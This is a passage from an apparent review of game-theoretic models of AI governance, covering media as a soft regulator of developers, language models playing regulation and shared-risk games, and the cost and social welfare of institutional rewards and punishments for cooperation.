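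| Developers | must earn more from a sale than safety costs | must face a fine above the safety cost |
| Regulators | stop enforcing | must earn more from adoption than enforcement costs |
| Result when enforcement costs 5 and adoption brings a regulator 4 | safe outcome can last | safe outcome breaks down |

Investigating developers is much less demanding than investigating regulators, which recreates conditional trust, with all its requirements, and adds the cost of journalism. An unsafe developer sells nothing, so developers do better by being safe, even without fines, and regulators gain nothing by paying for enforcement. The drawback is that nobody is left to enforce the rules if the commentators stop investigating. Where unsafe systems do more harm than good, both versions also have a second stable state, in which users refuse AI and commentators therefore have no audience to investigate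 for.

The simulations with an investigation cost of 5 fit the formula. When reputation was worth little, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Stronger reputational incentives reversed both changes.

The model probably overstates how durable good journalism is. It assumes that a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong equally often whatever developers do, but if almost all developers were safe, such a commentator could call every system safe and almost always be right. The model also leaves out users who adopt without reading anything, since its users can only follow the advice or never adopt.

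### When users stop reading

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) include those users and remove the regulator. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a good media outlet or follow a bad one. The good outlet charges a fee and is right 90% of the time, while the bad one is free and right half the time. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, and the developer gains 0.4 from a sale.

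If everyone follows the good outlet, a safe developer sells to 90% of users and an unsafe one to 10%. The difference in revenue is 0.32, so safety cannot be more profitable if it costs more than that. In the simulations, cooperation broke down when the safety cost passed about 0.25, which is still over 60% of the revenue from a sale.

The reported limit on the outlet's fee, about 0.35, looks too high. The outlet's advice is most valuable when two thirds of developers are safe, because adopting without advice and not adopting then both earn 0 on average. Even then, following the outlet earns only 0.21 before the fee, so readers should disappear in the long run if the fee is above 0.21. The paper's replicator equations contain a factor that the standard ones lack, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

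When the fee and the safety cost are both 0.1, readers and safe developers support each other for a while. But once more than 82% of developers are safe, users do better by adopting blindly and saving the fee. When fewer than 31% of users follow the good outlet, developers gain by cutting safety, which makes the outlet worth paying for again. This is much like the enforcement cycle among regulators, with readers in place of inspectors.

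Some populations never enter the cycle. With a safety cost of 0.2 and a fee of 0.05, a population that began with 50% of its developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45% ended with no safe developers and no adoption. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.2 million starting mixes, and 38.6% of them led to this collapse. Nobody knows which starting mixes are realistic, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance of failure in the real world. In simulations of finite populations, where users and developers occasionally try something new, populations could escape from collapse.

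Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give an example from May 2024, when Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and the press, and Google changed the feature. Anyone could see the mistake, so investigating it took almost no effort. The model covers only harm to the user. It leaves out outlets that are biased for or against AI and users who hear conflicting reports. These omissions probably matter more for serious risks than for funny ones.

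### Language models as players

There is almost no data on how users, developers and regulators respond to one another, so the group also tried having language models play these roles. They used a program that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) describe in *FAIRGAME*. An experimenter supplies the payoffs and a description of the game, and can give the players personalities or change the language. The program writes a prompt for each player, records the players' choices and adds them to the next round's prompts. Duong co-wrote both studies that applied the program to AI regulation, but he did not work on the program.

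For the media game, Balabanova and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. Each game lasted one round, with the same model playing all four roles. They gave each player a description of the roles, the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices, and an instruction to maximise its rewards by choosing "Option A" or "Option B".

As the theory predicted, commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough. When they investigated developers, developers were mostly safe and regulators rarely enforced the rules, which also matched the theory. When commentators investigated regulators instead, regulators still rarely enforced the rules, contrary to the theory, and developers were less safe.

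The prompt may have affected these choices because it never states which option stands for which behaviour. It describes lenient regulation, fast development and rejection of AI first, but in the payoff list Option A means enforcement, safety and adoption. A model that matched Option A with the first behaviour described would have got three of the four roles backwards.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* uses the same two models in the game without commentators. In single rounds, the models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways.

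| Users | Enforcement cost | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see enforcement | 0.5 | Mostly no trust | Mostly no trust | Adoption only if ε is above 0 |
| Cannot see enforcement | 5 | Mostly no trust | Trust, compliance and enforcement | Unsafe adoption if ε is above 0, otherwise none |
| Trust conditionally | 0.5 | Trust, compliance and enforcement | No trust, compliance or enforcement | Trust, compliance and enforcement |
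| Trust conditionally | 5 | Leaned towards trust and compliance | No trust, compliance or enforcement | Little or no adoption |

Neither model simply maximised its payoff. When enforcement was costly and ε was 0.2, the users played by GPT-4o mostly refused AI, although even an unsafe system would have given them a higher payoff than refusing.

The results changed again when the game lasted ten rounds. Developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but became less cooperative, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave one role at a time a personality trait, making the user cautious or the regulator strict, for example, in a setting where GPT-4o had favoured full cooperation. Most of these games then ended with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement.

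This sensitivity makes the games weak evidence about people or firms. Running one model many times does not produce a sample of different people, and the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. The models' prior knowledge is another problem. When Buscemi and colleagues disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard cooperation game, as a story about plane-crash survivors, the models still recognised it. The regulation game is less familiar, but the models were trained on a great deal of text about AI companies and governments.

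GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also old models, and nobody seems to have rerun the regulation games on current ones. Tests of other games suggest the results would change. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, whereas an earlier comparison ranked OpenAI's model last. Small models, at least, may also have trouble understanding the games. In an AI race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time.

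*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), by Huynh, Pham, Han and colleagues, reports the most informative newer test. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with some probability. Four of the five models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money.

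Several of the models could identify which choice was worth more at a given risk, but their play barely changed with the risk. The wording of the goal had a much larger effect. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18 units to 0.3 when the prompt added that only the player's own cash mattered. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to risk. Half reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

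## What incentives cost and whether they raise social welfare

An institution can encourage cooperation by rewarding people who cooperate or punishing those who don't, but both cost money. Duong and Han (2021) work out the cheapest incentive that achieves a chosen level of cooperation in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. They give the United Nations and the European Union as examples of such institutions.

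### The smallest incentive that works

The simplest case is the Donation game from the five-person example, in which a cooperator gives up c and the other person receives b. In a population of N people, a cooperator earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector. The b/(N − 1) term arises because a defector has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator does. Duong and Han write the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's as δ, which is always negative in this game and was −1.5 in the five-person example.

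The institution either adds θ to every cooperator's payoff or takes θ from every defector's, and at first we can assume that this costs it θ per person. Both policies change the payoff difference from δ to δ + θ. They therefore have the same effect on who copies whom, and differ only in cost. For the population to spend at least a share ω of its time cooperating, θ must be at least

θ₀ = −δ + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1) × β),

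where ln is the natural logarithm. For a target of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the incentive only has to cancel the cooperator's disadvantage. Higher targets need more, especially in small populations or when payoffs have little influence on copying.

In larger populations with strong selection, a small error in estimating δ can change the outcome almost completely. With 50 people, b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10, the disadvantage δ is 1.037. An incentive 1% below δ produces cooperation 0.6% of the time, and one 1% above it produces cooperation 99.4% of the time. A real institution could only estimate δ, so it would have good reason to pay more than the formula requires.

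### Why paying more per person can cost less

Duong and Han count the institution's total cost from when one person in a uniform population switches behaviour until everyone behaves alike again. The switch is equally likely to produce a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators. At each step, the institution pays θ for every cooperator if it uses rewards, or for every defector if it uses punishment.

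Their first main result is that reward is cheaper than punishment when θ is below −δ, and more expensive when θ is above it. A weak incentive leaves most of the population defecting, so there are few people to reward and many to punish. Under a strong incentive, most people cooperate, so there are many to reward and few to punish. When β is low, reward is therefore cheaper for targets below 50% cooperation, and punishment is cheaper above that.

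The second result is that the effect of θ on the total cost depends on whether β exceeds a critical value. Up to that value, the total cost never falls as θ rises, so the minimum incentive θ₀ is the cheapest. Beyond it, the total cost rises, falls and then rises again, and a larger incentive can be cheaper than the minimum. Duong and Han prove that the total cost must fall somewhere for every population size. They prove the exact pattern only for populations up to a certain size, at least 100 according to their numerical checks, and conjecture that it holds for all sizes.

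Their smallest example has three people, with b = 1.8 and c = 1, which gives δ = −1.9 and a critical β of 5.75. At β = 1, a target of 70% cooperation needs a reward of about 2.32, and any larger reward raises the total cost. At β = 10, the minimum reward for the same target falls to 1.94, with a total cost of 26.4. Raising the reward to 2.16 lowers the total cost to 25.6 and raises cooperation from 70% to 99.5%.

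A reward of 1.94 barely outweighs cooperators' disadvantage of 1.9, so cooperators and defectors earn almost the same. Each group therefore copies the other, and the population takes a long time to settle. The institution expects to pay 13.6 individual rewards before everyone behaves alike. If the reward is 11% larger, cooperation usually wins quickly and the expected number of rewards drops 13%, to 11.9, so the institution spends slightly less in total.

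In a group of three, the effect requires almost deterministic copying. At the critical β, with no incentive in place, a defector who looked at a cooperator would copy them about once in 56,000 times. With 50 people, the critical β is 3.04 and that probability rises to about 4%, so the effect is much more plausible in larger populations.

The total cost leaves out periods when everyone behaves alike. This is correct for an institution that suspends rewards once everyone cooperates and resumes them at the first defection, but many real subsidies continue as long as people qualify. If newcomers were rare and the institution kept paying, the three-person population would cost it about 4.1 per step on average with the smaller reward and 6.4 with the larger one, so paying more per person would no longer save money. Punishment doesn't have this problem because there is nobody to punish when everyone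 cooperates.

### Mixed incentives and other extensions

An institution can also switch between the two policies. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) studies an institution that either rewards all the cooperators or punishes all the defectors at each step, whichever is cheaper. If both cost the same per person, the institution targets the smaller group. The formulas give these totals for the three-person example at β = 10.

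| Policy | θ = 1.94 (70% cooperation) | θ = 2.16 (99.5% cooperation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 26.4 | 25.6 |
| Punishment only | 25.2 | 21.1 |
| Mixed | 17.2 | 15.6 |

The mixed policy never costs more than either policy alone, and its advantage grows with the population. With 100 people and very weak selection, it costs about 27% as much. It costs nothing when everyone behaves alike, since the smaller group is then empty. However, the institution must know how many people are cooperating at each moment. If one policy is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, the mixed policy amounts to always using the more efficient one.

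Duong and colleagues also point out that the cost formula wrongly treats the two starting points as equally likely. If the population cooperates most of the time, a newcomer will usually be a defector among cooperators. They still defend the formula as a guide to costs over an intermediate period, long enough for one behaviour to take over but too short for the next newcomer to appear. In the three-person example, weighting the starting points correctly strengthens the original result, with the larger reward costing 21.5 in total and the smaller one 26.9.

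Later work by the same three researchers covers rewards that depend on the number of cooperators. In the simplest scheme, the institution stops rewarding cooperators once their number exceeds a set threshold. This avoids the largest payments, but in the Donation game cooperators are at a disadvantage again as soon as the rewards stop, so an institution that stops too early loses the cooperation it paid for.

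The three have also extended the cost analysis to other two-player games and to collective-risk games, such as the shared-fund game that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models. These games are harder to analyse because δ changes with the number of cooperators, and the original proofs require it to be constant. Balabanova, Duong and Han have added mutation to public goods games, in which people contribute to a shared pot, whereas the original cost formulas assume that mutation is very rare.

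### When more cooperation lowers welfare

All this work takes the level of cooperation as the goal. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) question that goal in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. They define social welfare as the population's total payoff minus the cost of promoting cooperation. They compare rewards and punishments from an institution with those that participants give one another. With each type of incentive, a policy can raise cooperation and still leave the population worse off.

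Punishment between participants shows how this can happen. Suppose a cooperator in the five-person game gives up 1 to take 3 from a defector. The cooperator ends up with −2 and the defector with −1, a total of −3, while two defectors would have had a total of 0. Such punishment lowers welfare until defectors become rare, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how long that takes.

For institutions, the main issue is how much of the money they spend reaches the people it is meant for. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), including Duong and Han, use *a* for the increase in a cooperator's payoff per unit the institution spends. If *a* = 1, a reward only transfers money, with no loss to society, but if *a* is below 1, some of the money is lost, perhaps to administration.

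In the five-person game with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 10, keeping cooperation at 99% requires rewards that raise each cooperator's payoff by 1.61. How these rewards affect welfare depends on a.

| Payoff gained per unit spent (a) | Institution pays each cooperator | Total welfare per round when all five cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.02 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.23 | −3.1 |

Without rewards, almost everyone defects and welfare is about zero. The policy in the last row achieves almost complete cooperation but leaves the population as a whole worse off than no incentive would, because each cooperator creates a net benefit of 1 and the institution wastes 1.61 to secure it. The break-even value of a is about 0.6 here and approaches c/b in a very large population, so a wasteful reward raises welfare only when cooperation brings large benefits compared with its cost.

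Nguyen and colleagues prove that the reward with the highest welfare is either zero or close to −δ/a, the amount that just cancels the cooperator's disadvantage. When rewards are wasteful, a smaller reward costs money without changing behaviour, and a larger one spends more than necessary. If a is above 1, every unit spent creates more than a unit of value, and once the reward is large enough, welfare keeps rising with its size. An institution that wants to minimise its costs would then choose a very different reward from one that wants to maximise welfare.

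Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of reward with punishment is less convincing. When the two are equally efficient, reward does better than punishment at every strength of incentive if a is above about 0.14 for five people, or 0.09 for a hundred. In the simulations, punishment rarely improved welfare unless the benefit of cooperation was exceptionally large. To show a case where it did, they used a benefit 25 times the cost.

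However, they add up welfare only over mixed populations, as Duong and Han do with costs. An institution may be able to stop paying once everyone cooperates, but the benefits of cooperation continue, and this measure leaves them out. With 100 people, strong selection and a = 1, moving from almost no cooperation to almost complete cooperation raises the measure by only 19%. With three people, the measure is highest when rewards produce 66% cooperation, even though the rewards cost society nothing and full cooperation would give a higher total payoff.

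Counting the periods of full cooperation can reverse the ranking. When everyone cooperates in the five-person game with a = 0.8, welfare is 3.0 per round if the institution keeps rewarding them, but 5 if it relies on punishment, because there is nobody to punish. The case for reward therefore depends on the institution being able to suspend payments then, which the paper does not discuss.

*Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), a longer review that Duong also co-wrote, extends the argument to other ways of sustaining cooperation. These include reciprocity, where people help those who have helped others, and letting people opt out of a game. It also covers experiments with people. The review concludes that anyone designing an intervention for the social good should aim for welfare and not just cooperation.

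### What would have to hold for AI

Nguyen and colleagues mention AI systems as one setting for such incentives but do not model AI companies. A government could treat safe development as cooperation and use the formulas, but only if several further conditions held.

The cost theorems assume that safe developers are at the same disadvantage however many others are safe. This fails in the short AI race of Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts. With a 60% risk of disaster, a safe developer earns about 10 a round less than an unsafe one when rivals are safe, and about 30 less when rivals are unsafe. A reward or fine of 15 would therefore keep a safe industry safe but would not change an unsafe one. A government would need a strong incentive at the start and could reduce it later, but the theorems also assume that the incentive, θ, is constant.

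The incentive models also assume that the institution knows, at no cost, who is safe. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, regulators pay for enforcement even when every developer complies, which weakens the advantage of punishment in that case. Nguyen and colleagues, however, count whatever a punished defector loses as a loss to society. The government receives the money from a fine, so fines reduce welfare less than the formula implies.

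Duong and Han note that funding incentives is itself a social dilemma, since everyone would prefer others to contribute, but they leave this problem aside. Rewards for safe developers would cost most when they worked best, whereas the rewards for regulators discussed earlier run out as offenders disappear.

The most important condition is that welfare must include everyone the technology affects. In these models, it covers only the players and the institution's spending. This narrow definition is also why more risk-taking appears to raise welfare in one zone of the AI race. In the five-person example with a = 0.5, each cooperator reduces total welfare by 0.61. If each one also spared outsiders more than 0.61 of harm, the policy would raise welfare overall.
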